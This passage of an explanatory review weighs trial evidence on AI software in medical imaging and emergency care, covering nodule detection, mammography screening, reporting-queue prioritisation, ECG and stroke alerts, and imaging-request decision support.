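| Lung cancers detected on the X-ray | 8 | 0 |

With the software, radiologists issued 22 more positive reports and detected 18 more serious nodules, or about 1.2 extra positive reports per extra serious nodule. Both groups had the same number of false referrals. Another 35 positive reports with the software and 31 without it were neither false referrals nor detections of serious nodules, perhaps because those people had a smaller nodule or no CT scan.

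The cancer result is less certain than it looks in the table. Doctors diagnosed 16 cancers by any means in the AI group and 8 in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. The eight people in the comparison group evidently got their diagnosis through something other than the X-ray report. Readers also can't tell from the trial how many serious nodules were missed in the two groups, because most people with a negative X-ray had no particular reason to have a CT.

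### An experiment in which the software was never wrong

In an emergency department, the doctor who reads the X-ray often also decides whether to order a CT. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) expected AI to reduce the number of CT scans these doctors order. They tested this with an online survey about pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can collapse it.

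In the survey, 231 emergency doctors in Turkey viewed 20 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with a pneumothorax. For each X-ray, the doctors first answered that they saw a pneumothorax, that they didn't, or that they were unsure and would order a CT. They then saw the same X-ray with the software's output and said whether they would order a CT.

| X-rays | Would order a CT before AI | Would order a CT after AI |
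|---|---|---|
| Obvious pneumothorax | 2.2% | 30.0% |
| Subtle pneumothorax | 15.8% | 51.1% |
| No pneumothorax | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| All | 8.1% | 26.7% |

Of the 966 responses that changed from no CT to CT, 777 (80%) were for patients who had a pneumothorax. But a CT would often have only confirmed what the doctors already knew, because they had recognised 93% of the obvious cases before seeing the software's output. The best evidence of benefit comes from the 339 responses in which a doctor had missed a subtle pneumothorax. After seeing the software's mark, the doctor ordered a CT in 211 of them (62%).

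Part of the overall rise comes from how the survey worked. Cırıl and colleagues counted a doctor who answered "yes" to the first question as not ordering a CT, although that doctor might have planned to order one. The two answers also contradicted each other in 30% of cases. When the researchers left those cases out, CT orders rose only from 11.5% to 16.7%, with no clear rise for patients without a pneumothorax.

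The number of extra CT scans also depends on how many patients have a pneumothorax. Half of the X-rays in the survey showed one. If 20 of every 1,000 did in a real emergency department, the changes in the table would add about 6 CT scans for patients with a pneumothorax (20 × 31.6%) and 56 for patients without one (980 × 5.7%). Leaving out the contradictory answers would reduce the second figure to about 3. The survey therefore can't establish that most of the extra scans in ordinary practice would be for patients with a pneumothorax.

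The researchers had also chosen only X-rays that the software read correctly. In real use, a tool would sometimes mark a healthy lung. If it did so for 3% of the 980 patients without a pneumothorax, and doctors trusted those marks as much as they trusted correct marks on cases they had missed, they would order about 18 more unnecessary scans.

After all this, 81% of the doctors said that AI could reduce unnecessary chest CT scans.

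### Fewer referrals at a Spanish hospital

A study of real orders had a more encouraging result. AuntMinnieEurope's *SERAM 2026* (2026) describes a conference presentation from a regional hospital in Spain that introduced software for emergency chest X-rays. The researchers compared August to December 2024, before the hospital had the software, with the same months of 2025. Referrals to lung specialists fell from 280 for 5,075 X-rays (5.5%) to 218 for 5,198 (4.2%), while chest CT scans went from 282 (5.6%) to 280 (5.4%).

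AI could plausibly have this effect if a clear result reassures doctors who would otherwise have referred the patient. But this was a before-and-after comparison, so the fall may have had another cause, such as fewer chest infections that autumn or a change in the referral rules.

The CT figures are also imprecise, and are compatible with anything from about one fewer scan per 100 X-rays to 0.7 more. Fewer referrals are good only if the patients who were not referred did not need a specialist. At the 2024 rate, about 69 more patients would have been referred in 2025, and the presentation, as reported, did not cover what happened to them. The researchers found that the software agreed with a later CT in 85 of 102 cases, but these were all patients whom doctors had chosen to scan.

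The software was least reliable for the findings most likely to need follow-up. In a pilot on 1,000 X-rays, it gave many uncertain results for lung nodules and for masses in the middle of the chest. The software might have affected CT use differently if the hospital had used it mainly to look for nodules.

### What older software did to breast screening

Breast screening has used software that marks images for much longer. The FDA first approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms (breast X-rays) in 1998. By 2008, American radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

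In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton at the University of California, Davis, published a study of 222,135 women at 43 American centres, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. NEJM Clinician reports that after adoption, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and positive predictive value from 4.1% to 3.2%. The drop in specificity means 128 false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, up from 98. Contemporary OB/GYN reports that biopsies rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate stayed the same. According to MDedge, sensitivity rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance and came mostly from carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread into surrounding tissue.

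The older programs made so many marks that radiologists had to dismiss most of them. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a program placed an average of 2.8 marks per case on 120 cases and marked 82% of the cases without cancer. All 19 radiologists recalled more women when they used the program. Their recall rate for women without cancer rose from 16.9% to 23.9%, although they also identified more of the cancers.

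Later evidence was mixed. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* summarises a study of 323,973 women that found almost the same specificity with CAD (91.6%) as without it (91.4%), and no gain in sensitivity. But a randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers.

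### MASAI: more cancers without more false alarms

The Swedish trial MASAI also replaced some of the human reading with software, but used a newer AI tool. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomised 105,934 women to this double reading or to a procedure in which AI first gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

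Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) then reported the main outcome, interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is planned.

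| | With AI (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers found, or about 1.1 extra recalls per extra cancer. The 8% rise in the recall rate could be due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from a 1% fall to a 17% rise. False positives were almost equal overall, though somewhat more common with AI among women aged 60 and over.

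Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this too could be chance (95% confidence interval, 35% fewer to 18% more). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, because the new procedure saves so much reading, and the upper end of the interval falls just within that limit. The subtitle of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is too strong for a difference of 11 cases.

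The rise in sensitivity has better statistical support but is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which is 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%. Most of the rise comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, but some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm.

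### Why recalls held steady in breast screening

The table puts the three trials on the same scale, per 1,000 people screened.

| | Further test advised, without AI → with AI | Increase | Cancers detected, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-dose CT, Seoul | 74 → 153 | 79 | 0 → 0 |
| Chest X-ray, Seoul | 19.1 → 23.3 | 4.2 | 0 → 1.5 |
| Mammogram, MASAI | 19.4 → 20.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 → 6.4 |

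The increase in MASAI was small partly because the AI took the place of a person. About 92% of the women in the AI group had only one radiologist read their mammogram, so one fewer person might have recalled them. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier report on the same trial, that single reading by itself produces fewer false positives. In the CT trial, the hospital kept the usual reading and added software to it.

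The Swedish procedure also limited the influence of the marks. Radiologists saw them only on the roughly 30% of mammograms with scores of 8 to 10, after first reading each one without them. Lång and colleagues expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall a woman over a doubtful finding.

Radiologists could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided together whether to recall the woman. The AI group had 2,023 of these meetings and 1,110 recalls, so at least 45% of the meetings ended without a recall. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which mammograms with high AI scores went to such a meeting even if neither radiologist had picked them out. At these meetings, radiologists can reject a false alarm before the patient hears about it.

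Recall rules probably matter too. After a mammogram in MASAI, the final decision was either to recall the woman or to return her to normal screening. A chest radiologist has the easier option of recommending another scan in six months, as a guideline does for many nodules. The Swedish radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them. European screening programmes aim to keep recalls below 5%, according to *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, whereas a hospital that offers private health checks may have no such target.

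Double reading can't be the whole explanation, because false referrals also held steady in the Korean X-ray trial, where one radiologist read each image. The number of harmless findings the software can reveal may matter more. Even without AI, radiologists reported nodules in a third of the people who had a CT, and the tool raised that to more than half. Few of those nodules will ever cause harm, but many are large enough that a guideline requires follow-up.

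None of these trials compared different recall rules with the same software, so nobody knows how much each part of the Swedish procedure contributed. A hospital could test one part by requiring a second radiologist to agree before anyone recommends a follow-up CT, much as LungIMPACT reviewed disagreements between software and radiologists. It could also change the order of reading. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a retrospective Korean study in which radiologists recalled the fewest people, 20.8%, when they read only the CT scans that AI had flagged. This would also save work, but no radiologist would look at the other scans, so it would need a live trial that counts missed cancers.

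## Tools that reorder the reporting queue

Queue prioritisers are programs that move suspicious scans up a radiologist's list. The FDA has cleared more than 87 of them over the past decade, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). A patient whose scan is moved up benefits only if the next step, such as a CT scan or treatment, also happens sooner.

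### Why moving one scan forward moves others back

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much time flagged patients save and how much the others lose. Suppose one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random. Reading times vary around an average of 10 minutes, and the software flags 20% of scans. The radiologist finishes the scan in hand, then reads any flagged scans before the rest. Standard formulas give these average waits:

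| Share of time the radiologist is busy | Everyone, in order of arrival | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 min | 6 min | 11 min |
| 80% | 40 min | 10 min | 48 min |
| 95% | 190 min | 12 min | 235 min |

The software doesn't change the average wait across all patients, because the radiologist does the same amount of work. In a quiet department, flagged patients save only about four minutes. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) likewise found in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* that triage saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. Triage also works less well when the software flags too many scans. If it flagged 60% of scans in the 80% row, flagged patients would wait 15 minutes and the others 77.

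Some of the patients who move back in the queue may also be in danger. Mastrianni and colleagues, who work at the FDA, simulated a queue of brain scans from patients with three kinds of stroke. One tool detected blocked large arteries and another detected subdural haemorrhage, a bleed beneath the brain's outer covering. Patients with these two conditions waited less, but those with subarachnoid haemorrhage waited longer because neither tool was designed to detect it. A few of them moved forward only because the software misclassified their bleed as subdural. The researchers have not yet checked these results against a real hospital's queue.

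Few live studies have looked at the patients who are moved back in the queue. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024) reviewed two studies of software that checked scans for brain bleeds before a radiologist read them. In one, the median reporting time for non-urgent scans that the software flagged fell from 512 minutes to 19. Neither study examined how long unflagged patients waited, or whether the delay harmed those whose bleeds the software missed.

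Flagged scans don't always get a faster report. *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time* (2020) found that software shortened reporting times for brain bleeds in emergency care. But *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* describes another prospective study in which reporting was no faster.

### LungIMPACT: faster reports, but no faster diagnosis

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, the largest randomised trial of this kind, which followed patients well beyond the X-ray report. The trial ran from July 2023 to December 2024, and the analysis covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five NHS trusts in England. The researchers randomly assigned days to prioritisation or no prioritisation. On prioritisation days, the software,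 qXR, sent an alert to the reporting list for each X-ray it classified as possibly abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately. On other days it sent no alert, but whoever reported the X-ray could still see the software's marks. The trial therefore tested the effect of changing the reporting order, and could not show whether AI helps people read X-rays.

| Median time from X-ray to | With prioritisation | Without |
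|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan, for any reason | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan that the X-ray report triggered | 6 days | 7 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The stage of cancer at diagnosis was also similar in the two groups. Even if the whole 13 hours had carried through to the CT scan, it would have shortened the median wait by only about 1%:

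13 ÷ (53 × 24) ≈ 0.01

The 53-day figure overstates how long patients with a suspicious X-ray waited for a CT, because it includes scans done for unrelated reasons, such as an emergency department visit months later. When the X-ray report itself triggered the CT, the wait was about a week, and 13 hours is about 8% of that. Patients may not gain even those 13 hours. If staff book CT appointments each morning, a patient whose report arrives at 3 p.m. gets the same slot as one whose report arrives at midnight.

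English guidance recommends a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Only 477 patients in the trial had a CT within 72 hours (241 with prioritisation and 236 without), and 172 had one on the same day (88 and 84). Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, says in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer* that the bottleneck is everything after the report, including telling the patient, booking the CT and finding a clinic appointment.

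The trial estimated the effect on time to diagnosis less precisely than the effect on reporting time. With 558 lung cancers, its results are compatible with a time to diagnosis between 17% shorter and 16% longer, or roughly a week either way. But a report that arrives 13 hours sooner could hardly shorten the time to diagnosis by a week.

Randomising by day may also have exaggerated the gain in reporting time. Half of the X-rays from ordinary days waited more than 47 hours for a report, so many were still in the queue when a prioritisation day began. Flagged X-rays from the new day could have moved ahead of them, which would have lengthened the comparison group's wait.

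Prioritisation may have increased the number of early CT scans. Based on the paper's counts, 3.4% of patients had a CT within 14 days with prioritisation (1,452 of 42,833), compared with 3.0% without (1,314 of 44,112), a difference of about four per 1,000 patients. A simple calculation suggests this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not account for the randomisation by day. The median wait for these early scans was eight days in both groups, but prioritisation could still have shortened waits. A scan moved from day 16 to day 13 would join the early group as one of its slowest and tend to raise the median. The number of early scans was not a planned outcome, and the extra scans did not lead to more cancer diagnoses (269 with prioritisation and 289 without).

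### Why the early result looked better

At a conference in late 2024, before the trial had finished, Woznitza reported that prioritisation significantly shortened the median time to CT, from 32 days to 27. Carey covered the presentation in *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*. Even in these early results, diagnosis was no faster, taking a median of 33.5 days with prioritisation and 30 without, based on 191 cancers.

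The interim analysis included 2,750 CT scans from 64,505 patients, or about 4 per 100. The final analysis included 13,347 from 86,945 patients, or about 15 per 100. Most of the scans in the final analysis were missing from the interim data, and those done long after the X-ray were the most likely to be missing. If a patient had an X-ray 30 days before the cut-off, the interim data could include a CT done 10 days after the X-ray but not one done 60 days after.

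Missing slow scans make both groups look faster, but they can also create a difference between them. Suppose prioritisation has no effect, and half of the CTs in each group happen on day 10 and half on day 60. If 40% of patients in one group had their X-ray too recently for a day-60 scan to count, compared with 20% in the other, the first group will look faster because it is missing more of its slow scans.

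| | Group with 40% recent X-rays | Group with 20% recent X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Scans counted on day 10, per 100 due | 50 | 50 |
| Scans counted on day 60, per 100 due | 30 | 40 |
| Average time to CT | 29 days | 32 days |
| Average once all scans are in | 35 days | 35 days |

This may not be what happened in LungIMPACT. The interim result may also have been a chance finding, or some hospitals may have supplied their data sooner than others. In any of these cases, the final result is more reliable, because it includes almost five times as many scans and at least five months of follow-up for every patient.

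### When the software and the radiologist disagreed

In LungIMPACT, the software's output and the human reader's report differed on at least one finding for 28,261 X-rays (30%). Experienced radiologists or reporting radiographers (technicians with extra training who interpret X-rays) reviewed 26,505 of these.

| Reviewer's recommendation | X-rays | Lung cancers diagnosed later |
|---|---|---|
| No actionable finding | 21,511 | 57 |
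| CT and referral to the lung cancer team | 672 | 232 |
| CT for a nodule | 559 | 52 |
| Referral to another cancer team | 52 | 5 |
| Respiratory review | 488 | 11 |
| Other hospital care | 146 | 0 |
| Action by the family doctor | 3,077 | 21 |

According to the paper's abstract, the reviews identified actionable findings in 6,750 cases, or 23.9%. But the recommendations for action in the table add up to only 4,994. The difference of 1,756 equals the number of disagreements that nobody reviewed because the researchers had limited reviews of less serious findings. The abstract's figure appears to come from subtracting the 21,511 X-rays without an actionable finding from all 28,261 disagreements, which counts every unreviewed X-ray as actionable. The correct share of reviewed X-rays is 18.8%, and in most of those cases the action was for the family doctor.

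The 1,231 recommendations for CT do not show how many extra scans AI caused, because the original report might already have described a suspicious mass and disagreed with the software only about whether the heart was enlarged. Some of the 672 patients in the second row would then have had a CT anyway, before any follow-up scans prompted by a nodule.

The researchers looked for cancers that the software might have helped to catch by checking whether the software and the human reader had each called the X-ray normal or abnormal.

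| Radiologist's report | Software | Lung cancers | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

If doctors had diagnosed the 53 cancers in the third row as quickly as those in the first row, the patients would have waited about 68 fewer days each, or 3,600 fewer days in total. Diagnosing all 558 patients with cancer 13 hours sooner would have saved about 300 days in total. Responding correctly to the software's findings could therefore matter much more than reading the X-rays in a different order.

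No one knows how many of those 3,600 days could be saved. "Abnormal" here means that the software marked any finding, even one that might have had nothing to do with the cancer. The people writing the reports could see the software's marks and had dismissed them, and Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the reporter definitely made an error. Some of the tumours may have been too small to recognise at the time.

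Sending every patient with a disagreement for a CT would be impractical. Reviewers found nothing to act on in 21,511 X-rays, and about 1 in 380 of these preceded a lung cancer diagnosis. The researchers suggest combining the software's findings with each patient's underlying risk, which might pick out a group small enough to scan.

### Same-day CT without AI

The earlier radioX trial, at a London hospital, shortened the time to diagnosis without AI. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, randomised half-day sessions covering 8,682 X-rays. A radiographer reported each X-ray before the patient left the department in some sessions, and within 24 hours in the others. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without it (P = 0.03).

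Faster reporting alone cannot explain this, because the median time to report was already only one hour in the comparison group, compared with close to zero with immediate reporting. The difference in what happened next probably mattered more. Radiographers could request a CT themselves, and they offered a same-day scan to every patient in the immediate group whose X-ray was suspicious for cancer. Patients can accept such an offer much more easily while they are still in the building.

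Immediate reporting did not increase urgent referrals. With immediate reporting, doctors urgently referred 3.7% of patients for suspected lung cancer, compared with 4.1% without it. They referred 1.0% for another kind of urgent respiratory appointment, compared with 1.6% without immediate reporting.

The result is based on only 49 cancers, 27 with immediate reporting and 22 without, so the true effect may be considerably smaller than 31 days. The trial also took place at only one hospital. A neighbouring hospital that did not use immediate reporting also had a median of 63 days, which suggests the comparison group was not unusually slow, but that hospital had only 11 cancers.

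### Heart attacks: an alert to a team that is ready

In a heart attack, there is much less time between the alert and emergency treatment. ARISE, a randomised trial in Taiwan, tested software that checked ECGs for signs of a type of heart attack in which a coronary artery is usually completely blocked. Doctors treat it by opening the artery with a small balloon, and hospitals that offer this treatment usually have a team on call.

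Among emergency patients, the median time from arrival to treatment was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 minutes without, a 15% reduction (P = 0.002), according to Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*. The longest waits seem to have shortened most. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* reports that a quarter of patients waited more than 137 minutes without the alerts, compared with more than 89.5 minutes with them. One would expect this pattern if the software helped mainly with heart attacks that doctors would otherwise have recognised late.

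Although the trial had 43,234 participants, its comparison of treatment times covers only 77 patients with the alerts and 68 without, and the same review notes that it was not an intention-to-treat analysis. The researchers also reported a different primary outcome at first. The American College of Cardiology's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Rapid Identification of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction With Electrocardiogram* (2023) gives it as the time from the ECG to the treatment room, which was 43.3 minutes with the alerts and 52.3 without. In the published trial, it was the time from arrival to treatment. Both times were shorter with the alerts.

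The review also reports 27% lower odds of death from heart disease with the alerts (P = 0.029). For a difference of that size to be significant, the trial must have recorded roughly 200 such deaths, with about 30 fewer in the alert group. Faster treatment is unlikely to be the main reason, because treating 77 people 14 minutes sooner could hardly have prevented about 30 deaths.

Unnecessary alerts could take up the team's time. About nine in ten of ARISE's alerts were correct, but other software may do worse. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* describes a Korean study in which AI detected 96.7% of these heart attacks, compared with 68.3% for doctors alone. The AI also wrongly flagged 24% of the other patients, while the doctors wrongly flagged about 16%. If the team responded to every flag, the extra false alarms could delay treatment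 for someone else.

### Stroke alerts and the teams that receive them

In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can remove the clot by threading a tube to it, usually from the groin, in a procedure called a thrombectomy. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested software that looks for such clots on CT scans. Four stroke centres in the Houston area switched it on one after another, in random order except that the academic hospital went last.

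The software sent an alert to the team's phones within about five minutes of the scan, sometimes before the images had reached the hospital's usual viewer. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the time from arrival to treatment was 11.2 minutes shorter with the software (95% confidence interval, 4.2 to 18.2). Before the software, the median was 100 minutes.

The alert came with a phone app that let the whole team view the scan and exchange messages, so the trial cannot separate the effect of AI from that of better communication. A later analysis suggests that communication mattered. Ebirim, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow improvements from automated large vessel occlusion detection algorithms*, found that each additional comment per patient in the app was associated with a further reduction of 2.6 minutes. The number of people using the app made no clear difference. With only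 four hospitals, though, the comments may have been a sign of a team that already worked well together.

After 90 days, 42% of patients treated with the software in use could live independently, compared with 32% before, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than an 11-minute gain would normally explain. Blockages in the main artery to the brain were also somewhat more common among patients treated before the software, which may account for part of the difference. The trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it could not measure how much work the software's false alarms caused.

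Non-randomised studies elsewhere have had mixed results. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Support Software for Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Picker, 2025) covers a network of 17 American hospitals that already had well-established remote stroke care. The time to thrombectomy was 156 minutes before the software was introduced and 157 minutes afterwards. *CATalyze-AI* compared two 15-month periods at two smaller stroke centres. The time from arrival to a transfer request hardly changed, but patients reached thrombectomy about 31 minutes sooner. Most of that gain must have come after the request, possibly from improvements unrelated to the software.

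### Does a redesigned service need the software?

Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals using AI for chest X-rays in this setting should leave out prioritisation. They suggest that services could instead have someone review each flagged X-ray immediately and, if that person agrees with the flag, start a planned set of further tests. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre describes a version in which a flag would automatically lead to a CT booking, a clinical review and a specialist referral before the patient leaves.

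The result in radioX came from radiographers and same-day scans alone. If a hospital can report every X-ray within an hour, software that chooses which to report first adds almost nothing. The studies that combined AI with a redesigned service do not show whether the AI added anything to the redesign. Woznitza and colleagues cite a Scottish evaluation in which the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51, but the hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through their appointments. At an English trust, the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6, but the trust had also reorganised its service.

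AI could still be useful where there are too few staff to report every X-ray immediately. Suppose a department takes 100 X-rays a day and can report 40 before the patients leave. If the department chooses those 40 without regard to what they show, it will catch about 40% of the visible cancers before those patients leave. In LungIMPACT, the software marked something abnormal on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 patients with lung cancer, or 90%. If the software flagged no more than 40 X-rays a day, the department could give most patients with cancer an immediate report without hiring anyone. The advantage would be much smaller if it flagged 70.

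*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with staff at the five LungIMPACT sites, who said that the value of prioritisation depended on the local workload. One radiographer worried that cautious staff would also request more CT scans. Extra requests would matter even more in a service redesigned to reserve same-day CT slots for patients with suspicious X-rays. Unless the hospital adds scanning capacity, each reserved slot is one that another patient can't have, and the delay moves from reporting to scanning.

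A trial could settle the question by offering every patient with a suspicious X-ray a same-day CT, and randomising only whether software chooses which X-rays staff report first. LungIMPACT's researchers calculated that they needed 265 cancers in each group to detect a 10-day difference in time to diagnosis. At the cancer rate they expected, 0.6% of X-rays, the new trial would need about 88,000 X-rays.

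## Decision support when a scan or referral is requested

If scanner slots are scarce, a hospital can also try to stop clinicians from requesting scans that patients don't need. Some software checks requests as clinicians make them. The clinician chooses a scan and gives a reason, and the software rates the choice or points out missing information. The clinician then changes the request, cancels it or sends it unchanged.

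### Rules, predictions and language models

Most of these tools are rule-based. A committee of doctors rates in advance how well each scan suits each reason for ordering it, usually from 1 to 9, and the software looks up the rating. Scores of 1 to 3 appear in red (usually inappropriate), 4 to 6 in yellow (possibly appropriate) and 7 to 9 in green (usually appropriate). The lookup uses very little information about the patient. For example, ACR Select, a widely used American tool, uses only the scan, the reason, and the patient's age and sex.

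A machine-learning tool could instead use past patients' records to estimate how likely the scan is to find something. It could consider much more information about the patient, but it would have the selective labels problem, because only patients who had the scan have a result to learn from. A language model can read a request in the clinician's own words and compare it with written requirements.

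Hospitals in the United States, Germany, Singapore and Australia have studied rule-based tools, and a London fracture clinic has used a language model to apply human-written rules. None of these studies tested a model that predicts what a scan will find. The rule-based trials are still relevant to AI because a more advanced tool would also have to get a busy doctor to reconsider a request.

### The American trial and Medicare's abandoned requirement

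In *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging* (2019), Doyle, Abraham and colleagues tested ACR Select on 3,511 clinicians at Aurora Health Care, a hospital group in Wisconsin. For a year, a randomly chosen half saw a pop-up whenever they ordered an expensive scan that scored below 7 and had a better-scoring alternative. The pop-up listed the alternatives, but the original order stood unless the clinician changed it. The software also scored the other clinicians' orders but didn't show them the scores.

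| Orders per clinician in one year | Without pop-ups | Adjusted change with pop-ups (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Scans that would trigger a pop-up | 17.0 | −1.1 (−2.1 to −0.1) |
| All high-cost scans, such as CT and MRI | 108.3 | −1.7 (−5.9 to 2.4) |
| All low-cost scans, such as X-rays | 370.1 | −9.4 (−21.8 to 3.0) |

The pop-ups reduced the scans they targeted by about 6%, and the effect lasted all year, with no sign of alert fatigue. Several earlier before-and-after studies reported reductions of 50% to 80%. Those studies covered other hospitals and tools, but much of the difference probably came from other things those hospitals were doing at the time.

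The total number of high-cost scans did not fall significantly. One reason is that, for the average clinician, 69% of the pop-ups suggested at least one other high-cost scan, so a doctor who followed the advice might replace a CT with an MRI.

Doyle and colleagues also looked for "indication gaming", in which clinicians change the stated reason for a scan to get a better score. For example, a head CT scores 3 for "headache" but 9 for "thunderclap headache", a sudden and severe pain. The mix of reasons was similar in both groups, which is mildly reassuring. But the whole effect was about one scan in every 100 high-cost orders, so gaming could have produced all of it without visibly changing the mix. The researchers acknowledge that their test was limited.

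By then, American law already required such tools for Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. According to *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a 2014 law required clinicians to consult approved software before ordering a CT, MRI or similar scan for a Medicare patient. Clinicians with unusual ordering patterns would eventually need permission in advance.

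The programme began with a voluntary period in July 2018, followed in January 2020 by a testing period in which Medicare did not refuse payment to anyone who skipped the consultation. CMS postponed the penalties several times, partly because of COVID-19. In January 2024 it paused the programme and withdrew the regulations, with no restart date. The penalties never took effect, so nobody found out whether they would have changed what doctors order. A bill introduced in Congress on 14 July 2026 would modernise the programme, according to AuntMinnie's *Societies applaud introduction of Patients First Act*.

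### MIDAS: scores that doctors rarely acted on

The German trial MIDAS tested the ESR iGuide, a rule-based tool from the European Society of Radiology, in 26 departments at three university hospitals. *Einfluss eines Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Systems auf die Quantität und Qualität* (Kröncke and Wollny, 2025) is the final report to the trial's public funder. For 16 months, doctors in every department had to choose a reason for each scan, and the tool scored their requests without showing them the scores. The researchers then randomly chose half of the departments to see the scores for 12 months, along with the scores of other scans for the same reason. Finally, they hid the scores again for three months to see whether doctors had learned from them.

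The main outcome, the share of requests that scored red, fell by 0.5 percentage points in the departments that saw the scores and by 1.8 points in the others. This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.69). The 99% confidence interval ran from 2.0 points fewer red requests with the scores to 1.8 points more. The 1.3-point difference is oddly close to the upper end of that interval, presumably because the researchers calculated the two differently.

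The researchers had decided in advance that a reduction of 2.5 points would matter, and the interval rules out a reduction that large. But only about 8% of requests scored red at the start, so a 2.5-point reduction would have cut red requests by nearly a third. The result is still compatible with a cut of up to about a quarter. Costs and radiation doses followed similar trends in both groups, although the researchers compared these only by looking at graphs.

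The tool may have made little difference because doctors rarely acted on its scores. In departments that saw the scores, doctors changed only 123 of 9,532 requests. They kept nearly all of the 659 scans that the tool advised against by scoring them red. Only 25 of those requests ended up in a better category, which would lower the red share by less than 0.3 percentage points. Kröncke and Wollny suggest instead that the hospitals had too few inappropriate requests for the tool to have much effect, but the red requests left plenty of room for improvement.

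Another 52 requests ended with a lower rating than they started with. The tool listed every scan with a score for the chosen reason, including scans that scored worse than the doctor's first choice. Kröncke and Wollny think the list may have reminded some doctors of a scan with a shorter wait.

Both groups had to choose a reason from the list, so the trial measured only what the scores added. If having to give a reason made doctors reconsider their requests, both groups would have benefited and the comparison would not show that effect.

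### What the integration problems did to the data

The tool registered 221,108 requests during MIDAS, but the researchers could analyse only 65,764 of them (30%). Kroencke, Dijk and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and insights from implementing clinical decision support systems for radiologic imaging*, explain many of the problems. Installation took 26 months instead of the two they had expected, partly because of the pandemic.

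The researchers planned to include a fourth hospital in the trial, where doctors could type the reason for a request in their own words and pick a matching suggestion. Most doctors didn't pick one, and even adding a word such as "please" could prevent a match. The researchers added synonyms and retrained staff, but the tool still scored no more than about 10% of requests on average, so they dropped the hospital from the trial.

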